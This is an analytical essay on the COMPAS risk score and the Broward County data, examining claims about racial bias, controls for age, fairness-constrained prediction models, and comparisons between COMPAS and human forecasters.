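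- The score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- No subscale ever lowers the score.
- At a given age, the score is lowest when the first arrest is as recent as possible and every subscale contributes zero.
- At most ages, the file contains at least one such person.

The researchers could check the last assumption fully for criminal involvement, partly for the violence score's criminal-history subscales, and not at all for work, education and drugs. If nobody aged 55 in the file had a clean questionnaire, the lowest score at 55 would be too high. But the lower edge of the scores is smooth and fewer than ten people fall below it for each score, which suggests the assumption is roughly right.

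If the manual's formula were exact, the edge would be a straight line. It is steeper for the young. Using 100 people with no known criminal history, Rudin and colleagues estimated the age term of the general score as

up to age 33: −0.056 × age − 0.181

from 33 to 50: −0.033 × age − 0.961

from 50: −0.021 × age − 1.534

The lowest possible score is about −1.30 at age 20 and −2.79 at age 60. In Northpointe's general-purpose norm group, the higher-risk label begins just above −0.40. To reach it, a 20-year-old would need 0.9 points from inputs other than age, and a 60-year-old would need 2.4.

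They then subtracted the age term from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. The predictions were poor, so the missing answers probably matter a great deal. Those answers are likely to be correlated with race, so the researchers tested whether adding race improved the predictions. The figures below are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual remainder, in raw score points.

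| Method | Without race | With race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Including race reduced the error by only 2 or 3 percent. The results for the violence score were similar. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

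A small gain in accuracy does not mean a small effect, however. In a linear model, adding a yes-or-no variable lowers the mean squared error by at most p(1 − p)β², where p is the share of people with a "yes" and β is the variable's coefficient. About half the people in the file are black, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. If the linear model above coded race simply as black or not, then

0.573² − 0.562² = 0.0125

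β is at least √(0.0125 / 0.25) = 0.22

By this rough calculation, black defendants scored at least 0.22 points higher than others with the same recorded criminal history, after subtracting the effect of age. For someone under 33, being four years younger raises the score by the same amount. The difference is small compared with the full range of scores, but it is enough to move many people across the cut-off, and it is consistent with a direct effect of several percentage points on the label.

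The 0.22 points may come from the missing answers or from age at first arrest, and they do not show that Northpointe's formula uses a proxy for race in the strict sense. The researchers' more cautious claim, that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" except through age and criminal history, is easier to defend. For every model that included race, they found one without it that was nearly as accurate, so the accuracy of a model that includes race cannot prove that the score depends on race.

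### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe answered in *Setting the Record Straight*, a commentary published alongside the journal version. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and respond to several of their points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza say that the formula in the manual is a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables are beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reply that it is an equation and that readers will naturally take it as one. Jackson and Mendoza's point about transformations helps Rudin and colleagues' case, because a curved lower edge is what one would expect if Northpointe transforms age before adding it to the score.

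A second objection is more damaging. Rudin and colleagues had checked that they had removed all the influence of age by predicting the remainder with and without age, and they found little difference. Jackson and Mendoza point out that age at first arrest stayed in the data both times. Because it is closely related to age, a model without age could recover much of the same information, so the check could have missed a remaining influence of age. Rudin and colleagues answer that they looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one. That answer is weak because the manual lists age at first arrest as an input.

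The third objection concerns criminal history. Northpointe counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they reran the analysis with arrests, the lowest remainders rose more clearly with criminal history. Their earlier finding that the score's dependence on criminal history "seems to be weak" was therefore probably due in part to the wrong count. They now think cleaner records might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. In the rejoinder, they did not repeat the test for race with the new count. Black defendants have more prior arrests on average, so better records could reduce the 0.22 points.

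Jackson and Mendoza also object to descriptions of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, repeating a complaint from equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study. They add that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues respond that defendants do not have this access. They also say that Northpointe was by then trying to make the model public under a patent.

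### The dispute over controlling for age

Rudin and colleagues used their age curve to criticize ProPublica's regression, which had found that black defendants had higher odds of a higher-risk label than white defendants with the same record. In the preprint, they wrongly said that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica had actually sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). In the journal version, they corrected the error and objected to the bands instead.

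The corrected objection is sound, because ProPublica's regression treats men of 25 and 45 as the same age, though their lowest possible scores differ by 0.87 points on Rudin and colleagues' curve. For the violence score, the difference is 0.92 points between 18 and 24, which are both in the youngest band. The median black defendant was 27 when staff scored him, and the median white defendant was 33. Those ages are in the same band, but the curve is 0.34 points higher at 27. The regression may have attributed some of this difference to race, and ProPublica's error in calculating ages would have made this worse.

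It is less clear how much of ProPublica's race coefficient would remain with a better control for age. Rudin and colleagues reproduced the regression on slightly different data and again found a large race coefficient, but they do not report replacing the age bands with their own curve. Other results suggest that some of the coefficient would remain. Plečko and Bareinboim still found a direct effect of race using a method that assumes no particular shape for the effect of age. The 0.22 points also remain after subtracting the curve. The age bands are therefore a good reason to distrust the size of ProPublica's estimate, but not to conclude that the true figure is zero.

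A rule that uses age but not race can also produce unequal error rates for black and white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. In their abstract they call this rule "as 'unfair' as COMPAS", but the gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, about twice as large, and they concede in the body of the paper that COMPAS seems more unfair. They also cite a simple model based on age and number of prior offences whose gaps match those of COMPAS. In their rejoinder they give an example of such a rule, which predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three.

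They also argue that by controlling for age and criminal record, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair. In their view, ProPublica therefore could not also treat unequal error rates as evidence of bias, because error rates do not control for either. This goes too far, because a reporter can ask whether race makes a difference beyond age without accepting that every difference due to age is fair, and can use error rates to examine a separate question.

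Whether researchers should control for age depends partly on its place in the causal graph. Rudin and colleagues say that race does not cause age, and Plečko and Bareinboim's graph has no arrow from race to age. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) includes such an arrow, which makes differences in age part of the indirect effect. Race cannot change when someone was born, but it may affect the age at which people enter the file, which contains only people whom the police arrested and the county scored. If officers stop black teenagers more readily than white ones, the black defendants in the file will be younger for that reason. Controlling for age then removes a difference that policing helped to create. Rudin and colleagues mention a fairness test that requires equal error rates within each age group, but they recognise the drawback that any policy aimed at young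 people will fall disproportionately on African Americans.

### Can race be a cause?

All the causal estimates rely on a question such as "What score would this white man have got if he had been black?" Some statisticians doubt that such questions have answers. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland popularised the rule "no causation without manipulation". Under this rule, a drug can be a cause because a doctor can choose which patients receive it, but race cannot because nobody can assign a defendant a different race. Khademi and Honavar nevertheless call black defendants the "treated" group, a term used for patients who receive the drug in a trial.

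One way to make the question precise is to ask whether the score would change if other people perceived the defendant's race differently. An experimenter could give jail staff the same interview answers with different photographs and compare how they fill in the questionnaire. This would test whether perceived race affects that step, but the Broward data include no such experiment. Perceived race cannot affect the later calculation, because the software receives only the completed form.

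Changing the man's race could also mean imagining his whole life as a member of another race, in which case his school, neighbourhood, job and arrests might all have been different. The direct effect is defined by changing his race while keeping his criminal record the same. Where policing is unequal, keeping his arrests the same means assuming that his conduct was different. Defenders of causal graphs can reply that this is why they separate the direct effect from the indirect one. But that separation is only as reliable as the graph, and the published intervals reflect chance variation in the data, not uncertainty about whether the graph's arrows are correct.

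*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* is more cautious. Its analysis of the COMPAS data places race at the start of the graph "by convention" and treats the results as a description of how differences between white and non-white defendants are distributed across age, record and charge, not as a causal effect of race. Plečko and Bareinboim's 6 points can be read in the same way, as the average gap in predictions between people who look alike in the public file, which exists whether or not race can be a cause.

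With the full questionnaire answers, researchers could measure how much of the racial gap in scores remains between people who gave the same answers. The software does not receive race as an input, so any remaining gap should come only from errors in the data. Researchers would then have to explain why the answers differ by race, which would require evidence about jobs, schools and policing that Northpointe does not hold.

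## Experiments that impose fairness on prediction models

Several groups of researchers have used the Broward data to build models designed to avoid COMPAS's unequal error rates, and have measured how much accuracy the models lose. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise 4 to 9 percent under three fairness rules. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that such estimates count arrests as crimes.

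### How to impose a constraint

A designer can impose fairness before, during or after training. Methods used before training change the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one by Faisal Kamiran and two co-authors that groups past decisions by a legitimate factor, such as the number of prior convictions, then changes some decisions in each group until both races have the same detention rate within that group. Johndrow and Lum's method, described earlier, also changes the data, by rewriting the inputs.

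During training, a model normally adjusts itself to make its prediction error as small as possible. The designer can add a penalty for the gap between groups, so that the model minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)²

The number λ sets how heavily the model is penalized for unfairness. At zero the model ignores the gap, and at a very high value it closes the gap however much accuracy it loses. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) use a penalty of this kind in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. They find λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They train a model with a value in the middle of the range, check on fresh data whether an unwanted gap remains, and then try a higher value if it does or a lower one if it doesn't.

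After training, the designer can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. Suppose a model correctly estimates each defendant's chance of committing a violent offence, and a court has room to detain 60 of these 200 invented defendants.

| Chance of a violent offence | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 30 people | 10 people |
| 30% | 10 people | 10 people |
| 20% | 30 people | 10 people |
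| 10% | 30 people | 70 people |

With a single cut-off of 30 percent, the court detains 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. To detain equal numbers, it can raise the cut-off to 40 percent for group A and lower it to 20 percent for group B.

| | Single cut-off | Group cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detained, group A | 40 | 30 |
| Detained, group B | 20 | 30 |
| False positive rate, group A | 25 / 76 = 33% | 18 / 76 = 24% |
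| False positive rate, group B | 13 / 84 = 15% | 21 / 84 = 25% |
| Expected offences by released people | 18 | 19 |

The group cut-offs equalise the detention rates and almost equalise the false positive rates. But ten people in group A with a 30 percent risk go free while ten in group B with a 20 percent risk go to jail, so the court should expect one more violent offence, an increase of about 6 percent.

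Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, derived the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and identified cases in which a constraint makes some subgroups significantly worse off. The ten people in group B are worse off in this way because a single cut-off would have left them free.

Predictive parity can have stranger effects. Under the single cut-off, 37.5 percent of the detainees in group A and 35 percent of those in group B would have offended. The court could equalise these figures by releasing 20 of the 30 riskiest people in group A, because 7 of the 20 remaining detainees, or 35 percent, would have offended. It would then be detaining people with a 30 percent risk while releasing members of the same group with a 40 percent risk, although there are more efficient ways to satisfy the constraint.

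### Why the safest rule has a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat the choice of a rule as an optimisation problem. Let d be 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime when released. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. The court wants the largest possible value of

utility = average of (Y × d) − c × average of d

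The first term measures the crimes prevented and the second measures the cost of detention. Detaining someone whose risk is p therefore adds p − c on average, so it is a gain exactly when p > c. That condition doesn't depend on race, so without a fairness constraint the best rule uses the same cut-off, c, for everyone.

If the court must detain the same share of each group, it does best by detaining the riskiest people in each, which means a separate cut-off for each group. The same is true if it must keep false positive rates equal, because any rule that doesn't use a cut-off within each group can be improved by swapping some of the people it detains for riskier ones. For example, a rule might detain ten people with a 20 percent risk and release others in the same group with a 40 percent risk. Eight of the ten would not have offended. If the court released the ten, it could detain about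 13 of the riskier people instead, of whom about eight would not have offended either. The false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent about five offences instead of two.

The two cut-offs could coincide by chance, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. They also show that the conflict can arise even when both groups have the same average risk, if one group has more high-risk people, whereas the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies only when base rates differ.

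They lean towards the single cut-off, partly for legal reasons. A court with race-specific cut-offs could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to race-specific cut-offs.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants to train their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding race did not improve it. It ranked people slightly better than the COMPAS violence score did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). They then simulated detaining 30 percent of the defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk, and compared each constrained rule with the single cut-off to measure the loss from imposing fairness.

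| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the single cut-off would have released the person. The last column covers only crimes by released defendants. But the single cut-off produces a wide racial gap, detaining 40 percent of black and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who would not have been arrested for violence, it detains 32 percent of black and 14 percent of white defendants.

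These figures indicate the direction of the effect, but a court should not read them as a forecast. They count violent arrests over two years, whereas pretrial detention can only prevent crimes before the trial. The sample includes anyone with a violent arrest within two years, but includes everyone else only if they spent two full years outside custody. A similar rule added extra reoffenders to ProPublica's file, so this sample may also contain too many violent reoffenders.

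The estimates are also based on the assumption that the court detains exactly 30 percent of defendants under every rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could instead raise the cut-off for everyone, which would spare people of both races needless detention. It could also gather better data, or replace jail with community supervision so that mistakes do less harm.

### Blending the fairness measures

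A designer who doesn't want to choose between the measures can combine them with FAIM, the method Zehlike and colleagues use. FAIM takes a finished score and makes three corrected versions for each group. The first is calibrated by replacing each person's score with the reoffending rate of people in their group who had the same score. The second gives non-reoffenders in every group the same spread of scores, and the third does this for reoffenders. The user chooses a weight for each version, and FAIM calculates a compromise distribution between the three. It then moves each person's original score to the matching place in that distribution.

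Zehlike and colleagues first tried this on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, with a score that greatly underrated one group. Before the correction, the score rejected 99 percent of the creditworthy people in that group. With equal weights on the three versions, the figure fell to 45 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 85 to 88 percent. The correction could improve both fairness and accuracy because the original score was badly wrong about both groups.

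FAIM changed much less on the COMPAS data, where only people close to the cut-off got a different label. In the published results, which compare men and women, only people with a score of 5 were affected. About 50 percent of the men and 39 percent of the women with that score reoffended. When the user asked only for calibration, FAIM moved just the women to the low-risk label, in effect giving women a cut-off of 6 and men a cut-off of 5. The other three settings moved both groups, which in effect raised the cut-off to 6 for everyone.

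Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning COMPAS instead of repairing it: "It seems futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing." Their evidence is weaker than that remark suggests. They expected the label to be right at least 90 percent of the time for people who scored 1 or 10, which treats the deciles as probabilities when they are ranks. They also acknowledge that even a well-calibrated tool will be right only about half the time for people at the cut-off. Their better evidence is that accuracy hardly ever rose above 60 percent between scores 4 and 7.

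### Which information the accuracy comes from

Plečko and Bareinboim measured how much accuracy a model loses when a designer removes each of three links between race and the prediction: the direct effect, the indirect effect through criminal record and charge, and the spurious effect through age and sex. They trained small neural networks with every combination of the three removed. The loss from removing one link depends on which others are already gone, so they averaged it over all six possible orders of removal.

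In the Broward data, removing the indirect effect reduced ranking accuracy by about 12 percent, and removing the spurious effect reduced it by about 6 percent. Removing the direct effect, which stops a model from treating people with identical records differently by race, barely reduced accuracy. That fits the two researchers' earlier finding that race had no direct effect on rearrest.

Removing either of the other two effects made the predictions less accurate. Removing the indirect effect narrowed the racial gap in predictions by about 5 points, and removing the spurious effect, which comes from age and sex, narrowed it by 3. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that removing the spurious effect is the better trade-off, since it narrows the gap slightly more for each point of accuracy lost (0.5 points against 0.4).

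These losses look much larger than the 0.01 drop in ranking accuracy that Johndrow and Lum found after rewriting the inputs, probably because the two constraints differ. Johndrow and Lum's method could give a black and a white defendant with the same record different scores, which offset the effect of black defendants' longer records. Plečko and Bareinboim require each effect to disappear separately, so one cannot offset another. If non-white defendants have longer records on average, race will affect the scores indirectly through a model that gives higher scores for longer records. To remove that effect, the model has to ignore most of the information about risk in the record. The accuracy lost by equalizing average predictions therefore depends heavily on whether the designer may use race to equalize them.

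### Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's challenge

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints may not reduce accuracy in any way that matters. They first try to establish that race causes higher COMPAS scores, then that ordinary models make the bias worse, and finally that a constraint reduces accuracy only when accuracy is judged against a biased measure.

The first step used 60,789 rows of COMPAS scores to compare black people with everyone else in three ways. One method gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups until the two sides look alike. Another, run in three versions, pairs similar people. The third is a causal forest, which compares similar people within many decision trees.

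| Method | Estimated effect of being black | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighting | 0.190 | 0.015 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 0.159 | 0.016 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching with caliper | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Mahalanobis matching with caliper | 0.176 | 0.016 |
| Causal forest | 0.124 | 0.016 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret this to mean that black people's risk scores are 12 to 19 percent higher "with all things equal", including criminal history. But their list of variables omits prior offences and the charge, so the estimates probably include the effect of longer criminal records, which most of the other causal studies tried to separate from the effect of race. The list does include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, custody status and the recommended level of supervision, among others. In Broward, the supervision level depended partly on the scores themselves,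 so comparing people with the same level could hide part of a racial difference in scores.

The size of the effect is also unclear. According to the appendix, the outcome is the decile score, which the researchers turned into a yes-or-no label for classification tasks. If the causal estimates are in decile points, black people scored only 0.12 to 0.19 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10, or 3 to 5 percent of the average score.

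The article reports similar bias against Hispanic people, but those results are hard to trust. The group called Hispanic makes up 731 of the 1,244 people in the test sample, or 59 percent. Fewer than 15 percent of the people in ProPublica's two-year file are neither black nor white, so the group must include many people who are not Hispanic, probably the black defendants.

### Do ordinary models amplify bias?

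For the second step, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression to predict the COMPAS label. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have the high-risk label in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. On their measure, this is a 20.6 percent increase in bias. They conclude that 79 percent of the bias in the output came from the data and 21 percent from the model.

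The increase is real, but it is weak evidence about COMPAS. The "training data" were COMPAS's own scores, so the experiment shows what happens when a second model imitates COMPAS, not that COMPAS amplified a bias in arrest records. The researchers infer that COMPAS probably adds at least as much bias, because other work found simple models to be more accurate than COMPAS. But a less accurate model does not necessarily amplify bias more.

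A yes-or-no cut-off can produce this kind of increase by itself. Suppose 60 percent of people with long records have the high-risk label and 20 percent of people with short ones do. A model that picks the likelier label will give it to everyone with a long record and nobody with a short one. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have long records, then

in the data: 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have the label

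in the predictions: 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B have it

The ratio between the groups rises from 1.33 to 2, although the model has learned the pattern in the data correctly. If the model output probabilities instead of labels, its averages would be 40 and 30 percent, as in the data. This amplification still matters to a court that acts on labels, but a court could avoid it by using the probabilities.

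### What happened when they added a constraint

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a series of models with a technique that relabels and reweights the training data. One version aimed to label equal shares of black people and others high-risk. Measured against the COMPAS labels, its accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for black people and from 82 to 78 percent for others. These drops look like the usual loss of accuracy from imposing fairness on a model.

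They then checked the models against rearrest within two years, using ProPublica's records with Barenstein's correction, and repeated the experiment with a constraint aimed at equal error rates. Their tables call a low-risk prediction "positive", but the counts below follow the usual convention, in which "positive" means high-risk.

| | Standard model, first run | Equal shares labelled | Standard model, second run | Equal error rates |
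| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people with the high-risk label (of 621) | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Others with the high-risk label (of 623) | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk (of 441) | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk (of 803) | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct labels | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

Under the first constraint, the model labelled only 23 of 1,244 people high risk and missed 95 percent of reoffenders. Labelling everybody low risk would have been right 64.5 percent of the time, almost as often as this model. Abolishing the high-risk label might be good policy, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say their results could support ending automated risk assessment. But the experiment does not compare a fair and an unfair way of labelling the same number of people, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues did so by fixing the share labelled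 at 30 percent.

The results of the second constraint are quite different and support Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's case much better, although the two call them "equivalent". The model labelled only eight fewer people correctly than the standard one, and the number of non-reoffenders labelled high risk fell from 141 to 39. It did this by labelling about half as many people high risk, so it also missed 110 more reoffenders. The error rates remained unequal, at least when measured by rearrest. The model missed 51 percent of black reoffenders and 72 percent of other reoffenders.

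### Is accuracy on arrests the wrong baseline?

The central argument of the article does not depend on the causal estimates. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges want to know who will commit a crime, especially a violent one.
2. The data record who gets arrested, and police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct.
3. So a model that predicts arrests well will overstate black people's risk compared with white people's.
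4. A constraint that lowers this risk makes the model worse at predicting arrests, but can make it better at predicting crime.
5. So a loss of accuracy on arrests need not be a loss to public safety, provided the correction is no larger than the bias.

The fourth step is possible in principle, as FAIM's experiment with simulated loan applicants shows. The COMPAS experiment can't test it for crime, however, because the second outcome also comes from arrest records. It replaces COMPAS's scores with ProPublica's list of rearrests, and neither records who committed a crime.

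The first constraint removed the high-risk label from a net 277 people, of whom 190 were rearrested and 87 were not. For the constrained model to predict crime as accurately as the standard one, at least 52 of the 190 rearrested people, more than a quarter, would have to be innocent. That number would be higher if some of the 87 had offended without being caught.

Much of the evidence that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite points to a different error. The gap between drug use and drug arrests, for example, suggests that many white users escape arrest, not that the black people arrested were innocent. Correcting a model for this error would lead it to label more white defendants high risk, whereas the constrained model labelled fewer people of every race high risk.

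Their argument works better for the second constraint. Under it, the model matched only eight fewer of the 1,244 labels, a difference that could disappear if as few as four of the rearrested people were innocent. They also cite the computer scientist Emily Black and her co-authors, who argue that designers can almost always find several equally accurate models and should look for the least discriminatory one. The second experiment somewhat supports that advice.

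The challenge is weaker against the estimates it was meant to overturn, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted arrests for violence, for which there is much less evidence of racial distortion than for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai agree that violent crime is what matters, but they count rearrests of every kind in their own test.

### How far the numbers depend on the split and the sample

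Researchers usually train a model on one random part of the data and test it on the rest, so their results depend partly on chance. Results can vary even when the test group is the same. The two standard models in the table above were both supposed to have no constraint, yet one labelled 300 people high risk and the other 431. One run gave that label to 18 percent of black people who did not reoffend, and the other to 27 percent. The article doesn't explain the difference. A reader who compared the second constrained model with the first standard model would conclude that the constraint had increased accuracy.

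Corbett-Davies and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over 100 random splits, with 70 percent of the data for training and 30 percent for testing. They do not report how much the results varied between splits. Each test set had only about 1,000 people. If one in six had a violent arrest and the single cut-off released half of those, a 9 percent increase would be seven or eight people, and the difference between 9 and 7 percent would be one or two. Averaging removes most of the random variation caused by splitting the data, but every split draws on the same 3,377 defendants, so averaging can't account for how another year's defendants might have differed.

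Choices made before training also affect the results. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai count scores of 6 or more as high risk in their main text, but 5 or more in their appendix. Zehlike and colleagues' corrections for sex changed the labels only of people who scored exactly 5, so the choice between these two cutoffs could by itself create or erase the whole effect. The file of 60,789 rows contains equal numbers of scores for recidivism, violence and missed court dates, so an estimate from those rows describes an average of three different tools.

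## Studies of human forecasters and of judges who saw the scores

Judges must assess a defendant's risk with or without a score, so how much COMPAS's errors matter depends partly on the errors people make without it. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, concluded that COMPAS was "no more accurate or fair" than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Their experiment is also relevant to proxies for race, because half of the participants were not told the defendants' race.

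### Forecasts from a short description

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's two-year file and hired participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 short descriptions that gave a defendant's sex, age, current charge, prior offences and juvenile record. After each description, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, then learned whether the prediction was right. The descriptions included race for one group of 400 participants but not for another group of 400, and 20 people in each group judged each defendant.

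Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 participants as the human prediction. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, reanalysed the answers and split the results by whether the defendant was rearrested.

| | COMPAS | People, race hidden | People, race shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct overall, by majority vote | 65.2% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
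| Correct about people who reoffended | 62% | 68% | 69% |
| Correct about people who did not | 69% | 64% | 63% |

(The last two rows count a tie among the 20 as a prediction of rearrest.) The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, since 1.8 percentage points is 18 defendants. People predicted rearrest more often than COMPAS did, so they correctly flagged more of the defendants who reoffended and wrongly flagged more of those who didn't.

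The participants and COMPAS both showed the racial pattern of errors that ProPublica had found. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both had false positive rates close to 40 percent for black defendants and below 30 percent for white defendants. The pattern persisted among participants who saw the defendants' race, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

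Dressel and Farid then built a linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions and was about as accurate as COMPAS. More complex models did no better, which suggests that the information, rather than the method, limits accuracy.

The participants' predictions often differed from those of COMPAS, however. The two agreed on 69.2 percent of defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Tan and colleagues turned the 20 votes on each defendant into a score from 1 to 10 and found a correlation of only 0.52 with the COMPAS decile. By their count, the participants and COMPAS were both right for 49 percent of defendants and both wrong for 19 percent. Only COMPAS was right for 16 percent, and only the participants were right for another 16 percent.

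The cases that people and COMPAS both got right were mostly easy. Defendants correctly rated high by both had an average of 7.9 prior offences and were about 30 years old, while those correctly rated low by both had an average of 0.34 and were about 41. The defendants whom both misjudged looked much like everyone else. Tan and colleagues tried combining the two forecasts in one model and gained very little, even among the defendants on whom people and COMPAS disagreed.

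### The racial gap when people cannot see race

COMPAS and the human participants disagreed about almost a third of defendants, but their predictions showed similar racial gaps. The participants saw only each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, so that information is enough to produce the gap without Northpointe's secret weights or the questionnaire answers about work and drugs.

In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel attributes the gap to prior convictions, which Black people in the United States are more likely to have, so they are more likely to get a medium or high score. Farid told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that leaving race out is not enough because "there are other things that are proxies for race".

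That is true in the looser sense of "proxy", but it does not mean that the participants used prior offences as a stand-in for race.

The two conditions allow a rough estimate of strict use. Suppose people who see race rate a defendant as bx + cr, where x is the record and r is 1 for a black defendant and 0 for a white one. Suppose also that people who do not see race behave like the race-blind linear model described at the start, so that they give the record the weight b + cd. Some algebra then gives

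change in the racial gap when people see race = c × (1 − R²)

part of the gap, with race hidden, that comes from standing in for race = c × R²

where R² is the squared correlation between race and the record. Tan and colleagues found that participants who saw race rated white defendants about 0.16 points lower, and black defendants and those of other races about 0.14 points higher. The gap between black and white defendants thus grew by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. If R² is 0.05, close to the squared correlation between race and the COMPAS label, then c is 0.32 and the part that comes from standing in for race is only 0.02 points.

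So the participants probably made little strict use of proxies. The estimate could be too low if people who saw race relied on it less for fear of seeming prejudiced. The two conditions also had different participants. The estimate applies only to human judgement, because Northpointe fitted its weights to data, and a fitted model can pick up a link between race and rearrest that no participant had in mind.

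### Equivant's objections and a test under other conditions

equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had counted 137 inputs when the risk assessment uses only six. A two-input model that matches a six-input one is less surprising than one that matches 137, but it still leaves a court to ask what the other inputs add.

The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-input model on the same people, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. With thousands of defendants and two inputs, the effect would be tiny. Lin, Jung and colleagues effectively settled the point in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They trained a regression that used the facts in the descriptions on the other 6,214 people in the file, then tested it on Dressel and Farid's 1,000. It was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

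Finally, equivant argued that matching the accuracy of the pooled participants reflected well on COMPAS, since pooled judgements are known to be good forecasts. This argument has some merit, because a judge decides alone, and single participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, several points less than the majority vote. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the criminologists' rebuttal of ProPublica, made the same point in the subtitle of *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, which calls the algorithm more accurate than humans and "as Good as a Group of 20 Lay Experts". On these data, though, COMPAS was only about three percentage points more accurate than one untrained person.

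Yes-or-no accuracy may also hide a difference between people and statistical models. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* used the same data and found that the models gave better probabilities than the participants did. A yes-or-no forecast would be "no" for a defendant with a 20 percent risk and for one with a 45 percent risk, so it would not help a court tell them apart.

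Lin and colleagues thought that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy. The participants saw only a few facts, all of them relevant, and learned the outcome after every case, whereas a judge may never find out what happened to a defendant. About half of the defendants had been rearrested, so a person who guessed "yes" half the time roughly matched the base rate.

To test these three conditions, Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 forecasts from 645 people, including some about the Broward defendants. Participants gave probabilities and earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers gave feedback to a random subset of participants, and varied the base rate by asking about either any arrest or only arrest for violence. All participants read the base rate repeatedly.

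| Correct predictions | Any arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the facts in the descriptions | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no arrest for anyone | 52% | 89% |

The results in the left column replicate those of Dressel and Farid. In the right column, people without feedback did far worse than the tool. Out of every 100 defendants, they were wrong about 40. At most 11 of those errors can be violence they missed, so they wrongly expected violence from at least 29 defendants. COMPAS and the regression avoided this mistake but did no better than a forecaster who always says "no", so the tool's advantage over people in predicting violence comes from not overpredicting it.

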